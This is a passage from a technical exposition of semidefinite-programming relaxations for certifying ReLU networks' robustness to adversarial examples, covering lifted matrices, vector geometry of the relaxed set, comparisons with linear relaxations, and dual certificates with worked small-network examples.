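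Only the constraint P ⪰ 0 connects the squares and products to the variables in the first column. It applies to the whole matrix, so the neurons can't vary independently of one another, as they can in the triangle relaxation once the input is fixed.

In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) replaces the ReLU equation with the inequality P[zⱼ²] ≤ P[sⱼzⱼ]. With one hidden layer, this leaves the optimum unchanged, because raising the diagonal entry P[zⱼ²] until it equals P[sⱼzⱼ] keeps P positive semidefinite and affects no other constraint.

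### Several hidden layers

With L hidden layers, v contains 1, the input z⁽⁰⁾ and the outputs z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᴸ⁾ of all the hidden layers. Each layer contributes the same constraints as before, with the previous layer in the place of the input:

maximize (c_y − c_y*)ᵀP[z⁽ᴸ⁾] + d_y − d_y*
subject to, for i = 1, …, L:
 P[z⁽ⁱ⁾] ≥ 0,
 P[z⁽ⁱ⁾] ≥ W⁽ⁱ⁾P[z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾] + b⁽ⁱ⁾,
 diag(P[z⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀ]) = diag(W⁽ⁱ⁾P[z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀ]) + b⁽ⁱ⁾ ⊙ P[z⁽ⁱ⁾],
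 diag(P[z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ᵀ]) ≤ (l⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + u⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾) ⊙ P[z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾] − l⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ ⊙ u⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾,
and P[1] = 1, P ⪰ 0.

For i = 1, the last inequality in the list is the input box. For larger i, it uses the intermediate bounds on hidden layers 1 to L − 1. The program has a finite optimum without these bounds, but when Raghunathan and colleagues left them out, it failed to certify more than 90% of the test images.

They compute these bounds with interval arithmetic, one layer at a time. A positive weight takes the previous layer's lower bound into the new lower bound, and a negative weight takes the upper bound. The formula as printed in their paper stops at the pre-activation. Its results need one more operation, the maximum with zero, to become valid bounds on the output in every case. Consider again the network with inputs 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.5 and the neurons

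s₁ = x₁ − 2x₂,  s₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1,  s₃ = z₁ − 3z₂ − 0.4.

Here s₁ lies between −1 and 2, so z₁ lies between 0 and 2, and the constraint is P[z₁²] ≤ 2P[z₁]. The interval from −1 to 2 is also valid for z₁, but it gives the weaker constraint P[z₁²] ≤ P[z₁] + 2. At P[z₁] = 0.5, the upper bound on P[z₁²] is 1 under the first constraint and 2.5 under the second.

The forward pass from x = (0.6, −0.2) gives z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 and z₃ = 0.6. Its lifted matrix is a multiplication table:

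| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.12 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| x₂ | −0.2 | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.12 |
| z₁ | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| z₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z₃ | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.12 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

The ReLU equation for the last neuron is P[z₃²] = P[z₁z₃] − 3P[z₂z₃] − 0.4P[z₃]. Both sides equal 0.36, since 0.6 − 0 − 0.24 = 0.36.

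### Why the bound is safe

The SDP's optimum is never smaller than the true worst-case margin. To prove this, take any input x in the box, run the network on it, collect 1, the input and all the hidden outputs in v, and set P = vvᵀ. This matrix satisfies every constraint:

- The top left entry is 1 · 1 = 1.
- P is positive semidefinite, because aᵀPa = (aᵀv)² ≥ 0 for every vector a.
- Each entry of P equals the variable or product it stands for, so each linear constraint on P is the corresponding constraint of the QCQP. The forward pass satisfies all of those, including the intermediate bounds, provided that the bounds are valid.

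The objective at this P is the margin at x. The SDP maximizes over a set that contains such a matrix for every allowed input, so its optimum is at least the largest of these margins.

The argument holds for any weights, however the network was trained. It still holds when we add constraints that every forward pass satisfies, so later methods could tighten the SDP without risking false certificates. But it assumes the exact optimum, and a solver that approaches the optimum from below may stop at a value that is slightly too small. A dual certificate avoids this because any valid set of multipliers gives a safe bound.

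### What a rank-one solution gives

Suppose the SDP has an optimal matrix P of rank one. Then P = vvᵀ for some vector v whose first entry is 1, and the other entries of v satisfy the constraints of the original QCQP. They are the activations the network computes on the input P[x], and the margin at that input equals the SDP's optimum. The bound is therefore exact, and P[x] is a worst-case input. If the margin is positive, P[x] is an adversarial example, so the SDP solution proves that the network is not robust.

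Solvers may fail to return a rank-one solution even when one exists. Zhang points out that interior-point methods, the standard algorithms for SDPs, converge to an optimal matrix of the highest possible rank, so they return a rank-one matrix only if it is the unique optimum. Zhang calls the relaxation tight only in that case.

When two inputs tie for the worst case, the SDP's bound can be exact even though the input read off from its optimal matrix is useless. Let −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, z₁ = max(x, 0) and z₂ = max(−x, 0), and maximize z₁ + z₂ = |x|. The true maximum is 1, at x = −1 and x = 1. The SDP's optimum is also 1. To prove this, expand the squares (z₁ − x/2 − ½)² and (z₂ + x/2 − ½)² and replace the products with entries of P. Both results are non-negative because P ⪰ 0. After substituting the ReLU equations, their sum is P[x²]/2 + ½ − P[z₁] − P[z₂], and P[x²] is at most 1, so P[z₁] + P[z₂] ≤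 1. The lifted matrices of the two worst-case inputs are both optimal, and so is their average, which has rank two and P[x] = 0. But at x = 0 the network's output is 0, its minimum.

P[x] always lies inside the input box, whatever the rank of P, because the box constraint is convex. Running the network on P[x] takes very little compute and gives a true margin to compare with the bound. In the example, that comparison would show only that the answer is between 0 and 1.

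### Size and cost

For the network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, the lifted matrix has 1,135 rows, one for the constant and one for each of the QCQP's 1,134 variables. The scores need no rows because they are linear functions of the last hidden layer. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,135 · 1,136 / 2 = 644,680 distinct entries.

Most of the entries appear in no linear constraint, so only the condition P ⪰ 0 restricts them. The ReLU equations involve only squares of variables and products of variables in neighbouring layers. They omit 333,011 products of two different variables in the same layer and 127,600 products between non-neighbouring layers, together about 71% of the entries.

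This condition also makes the program computationally demanding. According to Zhang and colleagues, the work in one interior-point iteration on an n × n matrix is proportional to n³, so doubling n multiplies it by eight. They note that memory becomes a limit too, because the number of entries grows with the square of the network's size. With the same hidden layers, a network that takes 32 by 32 colour images has 3,072 inputs instead of 784. Its matrix has 3,423 rows and 5.9 million distinct entries, and each iteration takes about 27 times as much work.

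Raghunathan and colleagues solved their programs with the commercial solver MOSEK on a four-core processor. The SDP took about 25 minutes per example on average, and the triangle linear program took about 5. At 25 minutes each, their 1,000 test images would take one such machine more than 17 days.

### The earlier program that bounds the gradient

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had published a different SDP earlier in 2018, in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. The two are easy to confuse because both use a matrix with 1,285 rows for a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, but the entries stand for different things.

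The earlier program bounds how fast the margin can change. Let f(x) be the score of the wrong class minus that of the right class. Moving each input coordinate by at most ε changes f by at most ε times the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives anywhere in the box. With one hidden layer, the gradient of f is Wᵀ(c ⊙ a), where aⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active and 0 if it is inactive. Raghunathan and colleagues let every aⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, regardless of whether an input near the image could produce that pattern. They also write the sum of absolute values as a maximum over multipliers tₖ between −1 and 1. What remains is the maximum of tᵀWᵀ(c ⊙ a) over t and a, a non-convex quadratic problem closely related to maximum cut. Substituting a = (1 + s)/2 and lifting the vector (1, t, s) gives the bound

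f(x̄) + (ε/4) · max ⟨M, P⟩ subject to P ⪰ 0 and diag(P) ≤ 1,

where the matrix M depends only on the weights. No entry of this P stands for a pixel or a hidden output.

Since the image x̄ appears only in f(x̄), one SDP per pair of classes works for all images. Raghunathan and colleagues needed roughly 10 minutes for each SDP and 8 hours for a whole ten-class model. The newer program must be solved again for every image and every wrong class.

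The drawback is that the gradient method's bound ignores where the image lies. Consider a single neuron z = max(x, 0) with −3 ≤ x ≤ −1 and the margin z − 0.5. The neuron is inactive on the whole box, so the true worst-case margin is −0.5. The gradient method still allows a slope of 1 and obtains −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which is too weak to certify robustness. In the newer SDP, the box constraint is P[x²] ≤ −4P[x] − 3. Expanding (z − x/2 − 1)² and using P ⪰ 0 as before gives P[z] ≤ 0.125, so the margin is at most −0.375 and the network is robust. This bound is still not exact, whereas the triangle relaxation, given the same box, would set z to 0 and obtain the exact margin.

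The earlier program also works only for networks with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the gradient contains products of activation patterns from several layers, so the problem is no longer quadratic.

The gradient SDP had an advantage in training because its dual turns the bound into a penalty based on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Raghunathan and colleagues minimized this penalty alongside the ordinary classification loss. On images of handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the resulting network had a certified error of at most 35%. The newer SDP, which was not used in that training, lowered this bound to 20% for the same network.

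## What the relaxed set looks like in small networks

Dropping the rank condition admits matrices that no forward pass produces. Vectors can represent these extra matrices, and in networks with one or two neurons their geometry is simple enough to compute the SDP's optimum by hand.

### Variables as vectors

A positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products. For a single neuron with pre-activation s and output z, some three vectors 𝐞, 𝐬 and 𝐳 therefore have the entries of the lifted matrix P as their inner products:

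P[1] = 𝐞·𝐞,  P[s] = 𝐬·𝐞,  P[z] = 𝐳·𝐞,
P[s²] = |𝐬|²,  P[sz] = 𝐬·𝐳,  P[z²] = |𝐳|².

Since P[1] = 1, 𝐞 is a unit vector. The relaxed value of a variable is the projection of its vector onto 𝐞, and its relaxed square is the squared length of that vector. From here on, s and z stand for the relaxed values 𝐬·𝐞 and 𝐳·𝐞. A larger network has one vector for each input and each hidden neuron. The vector of a pre-activation is the weighted sum of the previous layer's vectors, plus the bias times 𝐞.

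Raghunathan and colleagues introduced this picture for ReLU networks. Only the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them matter. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita point out in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) that rotating all the vectors together leaves P unchanged, so 𝐞 can have any fixed direction. Letting 𝐞 point upwards is convenient because the value of a variable is then the height of its vector.

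In a real forward pass, every vector is a multiple of 𝐞, so 𝐬 = s𝐞, 𝐳 = z𝐞, and so on. Conversely, if all the vectors lie on the line through 𝐞, then P has rank one. The SDP is therefore exact if and only if it has an optimal solution whose vectors all lie on that line. If a feasible P has rank greater than one, some vector has a component perpendicular to 𝐞, so its squared length exceeds the square of its component along 𝐞.

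The SDP's constraints limit these sideways components. For a variable between l and u, the box constraint becomes |𝐬|² ≤ (l + u)s − lu, which rearranges to

|𝐬 − ½(l + u)𝐞| ≤ ½(u − l).

This is a ball with the segment from l𝐞 to u𝐞 as a diameter. At height s, the sideways component of 𝐬 can have length at most √((u − s)(s − l)). This bound is zero at s = l and s = u, and largest halfway between them.

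The ReLU equation z² = zs becomes |𝐳|² = 𝐳·𝐬. Completing the square gives |𝐳 − 𝐬/2| = |𝐬|/2, so 𝐳 lies on a sphere whose diameter runs from 0 to 𝐬. The linear constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s leave only the part of this sphere at height max(s, 0) or above, which Zhang calls a spherical cap.

If 𝐬 lies along 𝐞, the cap is a single point at height max(s, 0), and the neuron's output is correct. If 𝐬 has a component perpendicular to 𝐞, the top of the sphere is above that point. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the same geometry for neurons in every layer and use the height of the cap to bound the error in each output.

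### One neuron

The centre of the sphere is at height s/2 and its radius is |𝐬|/2, so the highest possible output is

z = (s + |𝐬|)/2.

The ReLU itself satisfies max(s, 0) = (s + |s|)/2, which is the same formula with the absolute value of the number s in place of the length of the vector 𝐬. The error is therefore at most half the difference between the two, and a constraint that keeps |𝐬| small tightens the bound. This explains why the SDP needs the quadratic form of the input box and why it did so badly without intermediate bounds. With the largest length that the box constraint allows, the upper edge of the relaxed set is

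z ≤ (s + √((l + u)s − lu))/2.

For l = −1, u = 3 and s = 0.5, the square root is 2 and the edge is at 1.25. The true output is 0.5, and the triangle relaxation allows 3 · 1.5/4 = 1.125. In coordinates with 𝐞 = (1, 0), the SDP's solution has 𝐬 ≈ (0.5, 1.94) and 𝐳 ≈ (1.25, 0.97). Its lifted matrix is

| | 1 | s | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| s | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| z | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

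The entry for s is 0.5, but the entry for s² is 4 instead of 0.25. The ReLU equation z² = sz holds because the entries for z² and sz are both 2.5.

When l = −u, the square root equals u for every s, so the SDP's upper edge is the straight line (s + u)/2, which is also the triangle's upper edge. For other intervals that contain zero in their interior, both edges pass through (l, 0) and (u, u), but the SDP's edge lies above the triangle's between those points because the square root of a non-constant linear function is strictly concave. Raghunathan and colleagues accordingly note that the linear relaxation is tighter than the SDP for a single ReLU in isolation.

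The difference is largest when −l and u are very unequal. At s = 0, where the true output is 0, the SDP allows outputs up to √(−lu)/2, half the geometric mean of −l and u, and the triangle allows outputs up to −lu/(u − l), half their harmonic mean. The triangle's error at s = 0 therefore never exceeds the smaller of −l and u, whereas the SDP's error grows without limit as one end of the interval moves away from 0 and the other stays fixed.

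| l | u | s | True output | Triangle's upper edge | SDP's upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.990 | 5 |
| −8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.833 | 1.446 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.118 |
| −3 | −1 | −1.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

In the row with l = −8 and u = 1, the relaxed output is above 1, although the neuron can never output more than 1. This happens whenever u is positive and l is below −3u, because the SDP's edge then slopes downwards as it reaches (u, u), so it is higher than u just before that point.

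The last two rows show that the SDP also introduces errors for neurons that never switch. With 1 ≤ s ≤ 3 the neuron is always active and outputs s. But at s = 2 the vector 𝐬 can have a sideways component of length 1 and a total length of √5, which puts the top of the sphere at (2 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.118. The inactive neuron in the last row gives the bound P[z] ≤ 0.125 found earlier for an input between −3 and −1.

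Substituting s or 0 for the outputs of such neurons before relaxing removes the sphere that causes the error. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, make these substitutions for every neuron whose interval does not cross zero and relax only the rest. The substitutions don't help with a lopsided interval that crosses zero. For those neurons, a verifier can add the triangle's upper edge, which is a linear constraint on the first column of P that every forward pass satisfies.

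### Two neurons that share inputs

An example from Raghunathan and colleagues shows what the SDP gains when there is more than one neuron. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the hidden neurons compute

z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0),  z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0),

and the objective is to maximize z₁ + z₂.

The true maximum is 2. If both neurons are active, the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. Every input with x₁ = 1 attains this value.

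Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so the triangle relaxation allows each output to be as large as (s + 2)/2, where s is that neuron's pre-activation. The two bounds add up to x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. At x = (1, 0), for instance, the relaxation allows each neuron to output 1.5, while the true output of each is 1.

For the SDP, the box constraints are |𝐱₁| ≤ 1 and |𝐱₂| ≤ 1, and the pre-activations have the vectors 𝐱₁ + 𝐱₂ and 𝐱₁ − 𝐱₂. Adding the one-neuron bounds gives

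z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + (|𝐱₁ + 𝐱₂| + |𝐱₁ − 𝐱₂|)/2.

The two lengths on the right are the diagonals of the parallelogram with sides 𝐱₁ and 𝐱₂. Their squares add up to 2|𝐱₁|² + 2|𝐱₂|², which is at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2. Since x₁ is at most 1, the SDP's optimum is at most 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414.

The relaxation reaches this value when 𝐱₁ = 𝐞 and 𝐱₂ is a unit vector perpendicular to 𝐞. Both pre-activation vectors then have height 1 and length √2, and the tops of their spheres are at (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.207. So the optimum is exactly 1 + √2, which dual multipliers can also certify. The input read from this solution is x = (1, 0), which is a worst-case input even though the bound is not exact. The error appears in the matrix entry for the product of the two negative parts, which is about −0.207. The doubly non-negative relaxation, which Zhang and colleagues trace to Brown and colleagues, forbids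 such negative entries.

The coupling between the neurons is easiest to see at x = (0, 0), where the true outputs are both zero. There 𝐱₁ and 𝐱₂ have height zero, so they can only point sideways. The first neuron's sphere is largest when 𝐱₁ = 𝐱₂, which allows z₁ = 1. But then 𝐱₁ − 𝐱₂ = 0, the second neuron's sphere shrinks to a point and z₂ = 0. Choosing 𝐱₂ = −𝐱₁ has the opposite effect. If 𝐱₁ and 𝐱₂ are perpendicular, both outputs can reach √½ ≈ 0.707. In general, the parallelogram identity gives

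z₁² + z₂² ≤ 1,

so the SDP allows a quarter of a disc, while the triangle relaxation allows the whole square with sides of length 1. The neurons share the vectors 𝐱₁ and 𝐱₂, so both outputs can't rise as far as each could alone.

This coupling explains only part of the improvement from 3 to 2.414, because each neuron still reaches its own highest relaxed value at x = (1, 0), where the SDP attains its optimum. The SDP is tighter than the triangle relaxation there because x₁ is at the edge of its box, which forces 𝐱₁ to point along 𝐞. The triangle relaxation uses only the interval for x₁ + x₂ and loses the information that x₁ is at its bound.

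A better linear relaxation of single neurons recovers that information too. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* describes the smallest convex set that contains a neuron's output together with all its inputs. In this example, the set's upper bounds are z₁ ≤ 1 + x₁, z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, z₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the second and fourth gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, the exact answer. The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but a fast algorithm can find a violated one whenever one exists, so a solver can add them as needed.

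Subtracting x₁ from the objective isolates the effect of the coupling. (A network can compute the new objective with a third neuron, x₁ + 1, which is always active and is replaced by its linear formula as above.) The true value of z₁ + z₂ − x₁ is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so its maximum is 1. At x = (0, 0), every relaxation that handles the neurons separately must allow z₁ = z₂ = 1, but the SDP excludes this point.

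| Method | Maximum of z₁ + z₂ | Maximum of z₁ + z₂ − x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 1 |
| Best relaxation of each neuron with its inputs | 2 | 2 |
| SDP | 2.414 | 1.414 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

Neither the SDP nor the best neuron-by-neuron relaxation is always better than the other.

Sharing a vector does not always help. In the contrived example used earlier against the triangle relaxation, two neurons both compute max(x, 0) for the same x between −1 and 1, and the margin is z − z′ − 0.25. In the SDP, both outputs lie on the same sphere but can be at different points. At x = 0, the vector 𝐱 can be a sideways unit vector, with 𝐳 at height ½ and 𝐳′ at height 0. The SDP's bound is therefore +0.25, the same as the triangle's, so it can't certify the network either. The slope inequality of Fazlyab and colleagues would fix this example, since for two equal pre-activations it reduces to |𝐳′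 − 𝐳|² ≤ 0.

### Many neurons with random weights

With more neurons, the competition for the shared input vectors becomes more severe. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of m neurons and no biases. A fair coin decides whether each weight is +1 or −1, each input lies between −1 and 1, and the objective is the sum of all hidden outputs. They show that

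- the triangle relaxation's optimum is always at least md/2;
- the SDP's optimum is at most a constant times m√d + d√m, with probability at least 1 − exp(−(d + m)).

Every pre-activation ranges from −d to d, so at x = 0 the triangle relaxation allows an output of d/2 for each of the m neurons. Relaxing each neuron jointly with its inputs still allows this output. If w is the neuron's weight vector, the input x = w gives the output d and x = −w gives the output 0. Both inputs are in the box because all the weights are ±1. The average of these two input-output pairs has x = 0 and output d/2, so any convex relaxation of that neuron must contain it.

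The second part relies on a lemma that holds for any weight matrix W and any output weights c, as long as there are no biases and every input lies between −1 and 1:

SDP optimum ≤ √d · ‖W‖ · ‖c‖.

Here ‖c‖ is the length of c, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this with matrix norms, but the same argument works in the vector picture. Let T = Σ|𝐳ᵢ|² be the sum of the squared lengths of the output vectors.

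1. The objective is Σcᵢzᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most ‖c‖ times the square root of Σzᵢ². A height is never greater than the length of its vector, so the objective is at most ‖c‖√T.
2. The ReLU equations give T = Σ𝐳ᵢ·𝐬ᵢ. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, this is at most √T times the square root of Σ|𝐬ᵢ|². Dividing by √T and squaring gives T ≤ Σ|𝐬ᵢ|².
3. Each 𝐬ᵢ is the sum of the input vectors 𝐱ⱼ with weights Wᵢⱼ. In any one coordinate, the entries of the vectors 𝐬ᵢ are therefore W times those of the vectors 𝐱ⱼ. Adding up the squares over all coordinates gives Σ|𝐬ᵢ|² ≤ ‖W‖² Σ|𝐱ⱼ|².
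4. The box constraints give |𝐱ⱼ|² ≤ 1 for each of the d inputs, so T ≤ ‖W‖²d. Together with step 1, this proves the lemma.

The proof uses the ReLU equations, the input box and P ⪰ 0, but neither of the two linear constraints on the outputs. For random signs, ‖W‖ is at most a constant times √m + √d with very high probability, and is typically close to √m + √d. Since all output weights are 1, ‖c‖ = √m. Multiplying the three factors gives a bound of order m√d + d√m.

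For m = d = 100, the triangle relaxation's optimum is at least 5,000. With ‖W‖ ≈ 20, the lemma bounds the SDP's optimum above by about 10 · 20 · 10 = 2,000. When m = d = n, the ratio of the first bound to the second is √n/4, which is 2.5 for n = 100 and 25 for n = 10,000. For n below 16, the comparison shows no advantage for the SDP.

The lengths of the vectors explain the difference. Input vectors chosen for one neuron alone could all point in the same sideways direction, with signs that match its weights, giving it a pre-activation vector of length 100. Different rows of a random matrix are nearly perpendicular, so input vectors that make one neuron's pre-activation vector this long make most of the others short. The squared lengths of all 100 pre-activation vectors add up to at most about 20² · 100 = 40,000. If the vectors are equally long, each has length 20. At x = 0, this allows an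 output of 10 for each neuron, while the triangle allows 50.

This picture also gives a tighter bound than the lemma. For a typical draw of the weights, adding up the one-neuron bounds (sᵢ + |𝐬ᵢ|)/2 lowers the SDP's limit from 2,000 to about 1,400. The triangle's optimum is about 5,400. The true maximum is at least about 900, which the network reaches when each input is set to the sign (+1 or −1) of the sum of its outgoing weights. The SDP's bound is therefore within a factor of about 1.6 of the true maximum, while the triangle's could be up to six times the true maximum.

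### From random weights to trained networks

The theorem's setting favours the SDP in several ways, so the theorem does not show that the SDP has a similar advantage on trained networks. With no biases and a box centred at zero, every neuron has l = −u, the only case where the SDP is as tight as the triangle relaxation on an individual neuron. In trained networks, the intervals are not symmetric about zero, and many neurons are always active or always inactive within the box. The rows of a trained weight matrix also need not be nearly perpendicular. If all the rows were the same vector of signs, ‖W‖ would be √(md) and the lemma's bound would be md, which is no better than the linear one.

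The objective also differs from a classification margin because all its output weights are positive. A margin subtracts one score from another, so the errors of different neurons can enter it with opposite signs. The lemma's bound is never negative, so it can't certify any network by itself. The theorem covers only one hidden layer.

In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments, the SDP's advantage over the linear program depended heavily on the network. They compared two networks of the same size on handwritten digits, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The first was trained to make the linear bound small. On a typical input, only 20% of its hidden neurons could switch, and the linear program failed to certify 22% of the test images, against 20% for the SDP. The second was the network trained with the gradient penalty. On a typical input, 75% of its hidden neurons could switch, and the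 linear program failed on 97% of the images, against 20% for the SDP.

A square-root factor also appears when the allowed inputs form a Euclidean ball instead of a box. Suppose each of 100 neurons computes max(xᵢ, 0) from its own input, and the inputs satisfy Σxᵢ² ≤ 1. The largest possible sum of outputs is 10, with every input equal to 0.1. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation allows each output to reach (xᵢ + 1)/2 and the sum to reach 55. In the SDP, the ball constraint becomes Σ|𝐱ᵢ|² ≤ 1. Each output is at most |𝐱ᵢ|, and 100 lengths whose squares sum to at most 1 have a sum of at most 10, so the SDP gives the exact maximum.

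*SDP-CROWN* turns this observation into a fast method for deep networks. In n dimensions, standard bound propagation encloses the ball in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* derives a linear bound directly from an SDP over the ball, with one extra parameter per layer, and proves that this bound can be up to √n times tighter than bounds that treat each neuron separately. On a trained image classifier with about 65,000 neurons, too large for the full SDP, it verified 63.5% of the test images, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN. Part of that gain comes from working with the ball directly, since a crude bound that multiplies the layers' largest stretching factors verified 47.5%.

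## What the dual certificate proves

The proof that z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 + √2 relied on the geometry of one small network. For a trained network, a solver provides a different kind of proof, consisting of a list of Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint. Anyone can check it using only algebra, without trusting or rerunning the solver.

### From multipliers to a bound

Take a network with one hidden layer and write its margin as m = cᵀz + d, where c = c_y − c_y* and d = d_y − d_y*. Each constraint of the QCQP receives a multiplier:

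| Constraint | Multiplier | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| zⱼ ≥ 0 | μⱼ | μⱼ ≥ 0 |
| zⱼ − sⱼ ≥ 0 | νⱼ | νⱼ ≥ 0 |
| zⱼ(zⱼ − sⱼ) = 0 | λⱼ | any |
| (uₖ − xₖ)(xₖ − lₖ) ≥ 0 | γₖ | γₖ ≥ 0 |

Here sⱼ is shorthand for the weighted sum of inputs plus the bias. Adding the multiplied constraints to the margin gives the Lagrangian

L(x, z) = m + Σ μⱼzⱼ + Σ νⱼ(zⱼ − sⱼ) − Σ λⱼzⱼ(zⱼ − sⱼ) + Σ γₖ(uₖ − xₖ)(xₖ − lₖ).

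On the forward pass of an allowed input, the λ terms are zero and the other added terms are nonnegative, so m ≤ L. If U ≥ L(x, z) for all real vectors x and z, including those that no forward pass produces, then U is an upper bound on the margin over the whole input box.

Ignoring the constraints at this point makes U easy to check. The difference U − L is a quadratic polynomial in x and z, so it equals vᵀQv for v = (1, x, z) and some symmetric matrix Q. It is non-negative everywhere exactly when Q is positive semidefinite. Collecting terms gives the blocks of Q (those below the diagonal mirror those above it):

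| | 1 | x | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U − d + νᵀb + Σ γₖlₖuₖ | ½(Wᵀν − γ ⊙ (l + u))ᵀ | −½(c + μ + ν + λ ⊙ b)ᵀ |
| x | | diag(γ) | −½Wᵀdiag(λ) |
| z | | | diag(λ) |

In this table, diag(·) turns a vector into a diagonal matrix. The dual SDP is then

minimize U
subject to Q ⪰ 0, μ ≥ 0, ν ≥ 0 and γ ≥ 0.

The multipliers λ may have either sign, but with one hidden layer each λⱼ is a diagonal entry of Q. A positive semidefinite matrix has no negative diagonal entries, so every feasible λⱼ is non-negative. This is the dual reason why Zhang could replace the ReLU equation with an inequality without changing the optimum. In a deeper network, the diagonal entry for a neuron in an earlier layer is λ plus the multiplier of that neuron's intermediate bound, so λ can be negative.

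Writing out U − L = vᵀQv and rearranging gives

U − m = vᵀQv + Σ μⱼzⱼ + Σ νⱼ(zⱼ − sⱼ) + Σ γₖ(uₖ − xₖ)(xₖ − lₖ) − Σ λⱼzⱼ(zⱼ − sⱼ).

This identity holds for all real x and z. If Q has eigenvalues eᵢ ≥ 0 and unit eigenvectors qᵢ, then vᵀQv = Σ eᵢ(qᵢᵀv)², a sum of squares. On a forward pass from the input box, the squares and the next three sums are non-negative and the last sum is zero, so m ≤ U. The proof is valid however the multipliers were found, and whether or not a smaller U exists.

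The earlier example with one neuron z = max(x, 0), an input between −3 and −1 and the margin z − 0.5 has a short certificate. With λ = ½, γ = ⅛ and μ = ν = 0, the identity reads

−0.375 − (z − 0.5) = ½(z − x/2 − 1)² + ⅛(−1 − x)(x + 3) − ½z(z − x).

The bound is negative, so this single line proves that the network is robust on the box.

Certificates for larger networks are compact too. The network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons needs 2,134 multipliers: 784 for the input box, 300 for the intermediate bounds and three for each of the 350 neurons. Checking the certificate requires filling in the 1,135 × 1,135 matrix Q and testing whether it is positive semidefinite. A standard factorization performs the test in about half a billion arithmetic operations, which take a computer a second or less. Finding the multipliers took about 25 minutes in the original experiments.

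Fazlyab and colleagues arrived at certificates of this form from control theory, where this use of multipliers is known as the S-procedure. Their method, DeepSDP, searches for matrices that satisfy

M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

meaning that the negative of the sum is positive semidefinite. M_in contains the multipliers for the input set, M_mid those for the neurons, and M_out the property to be proved. They show that any solution proves the property for every allowed input. Azuma and colleagues point out that DeepSDP can be read as the dual of a semidefinite relaxation of this kind.

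If a neuron is known to be active on the whole box, the constraint z ≥ s holds with equality, so Fazlyab and colleagues let its multiplier ν take either sign. They do the same for the multiplier of z ≥ 0 if the neuron is known to be inactive on the whole box.

### A certificate for two neurons

The network with z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and inputs between −1 and 1 has the following certificate for the bound 1 + √2:

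For the network z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1, the dual certificate proves that z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 + √2. It does so through this identity, with decimal coefficients rounded to four places:
1 + √2 − (z₁ + z₂) =
 0.8536(1 − x₁²) + 0.3536(1 − x₂²)
 + 0.3536(x₂ − z₁ + z₂)²
 + 0.8536(x₁ − 0.4142(z₁ + z₂))²
 + 0.2071(z₁ + z₂ − 2.4142)²
 − 0.7071[z₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) + z₂(z₂ − x₁ + x₂)].
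The first two terms are nonnegative because of the input bounds, and the next three are positive multiples of squares. The bracket is zero because each ReLU output equals either zero or its input, so the right-hand side is nonnegative.

The box multipliers are γ₁ = (2 + √2)/4 ≈ 0.8536 and γ₂ = √2/4 ≈ 0.3536, and both neurons have λ = √2/2 ≈ 0.7071. The other two coefficients are √2 − 1 ≈ 0.4142 and (√2 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.2071. The multipliers μ and ν are zero, so the proof doesn't use the constraints z ≥ 0 or z ≥ s.

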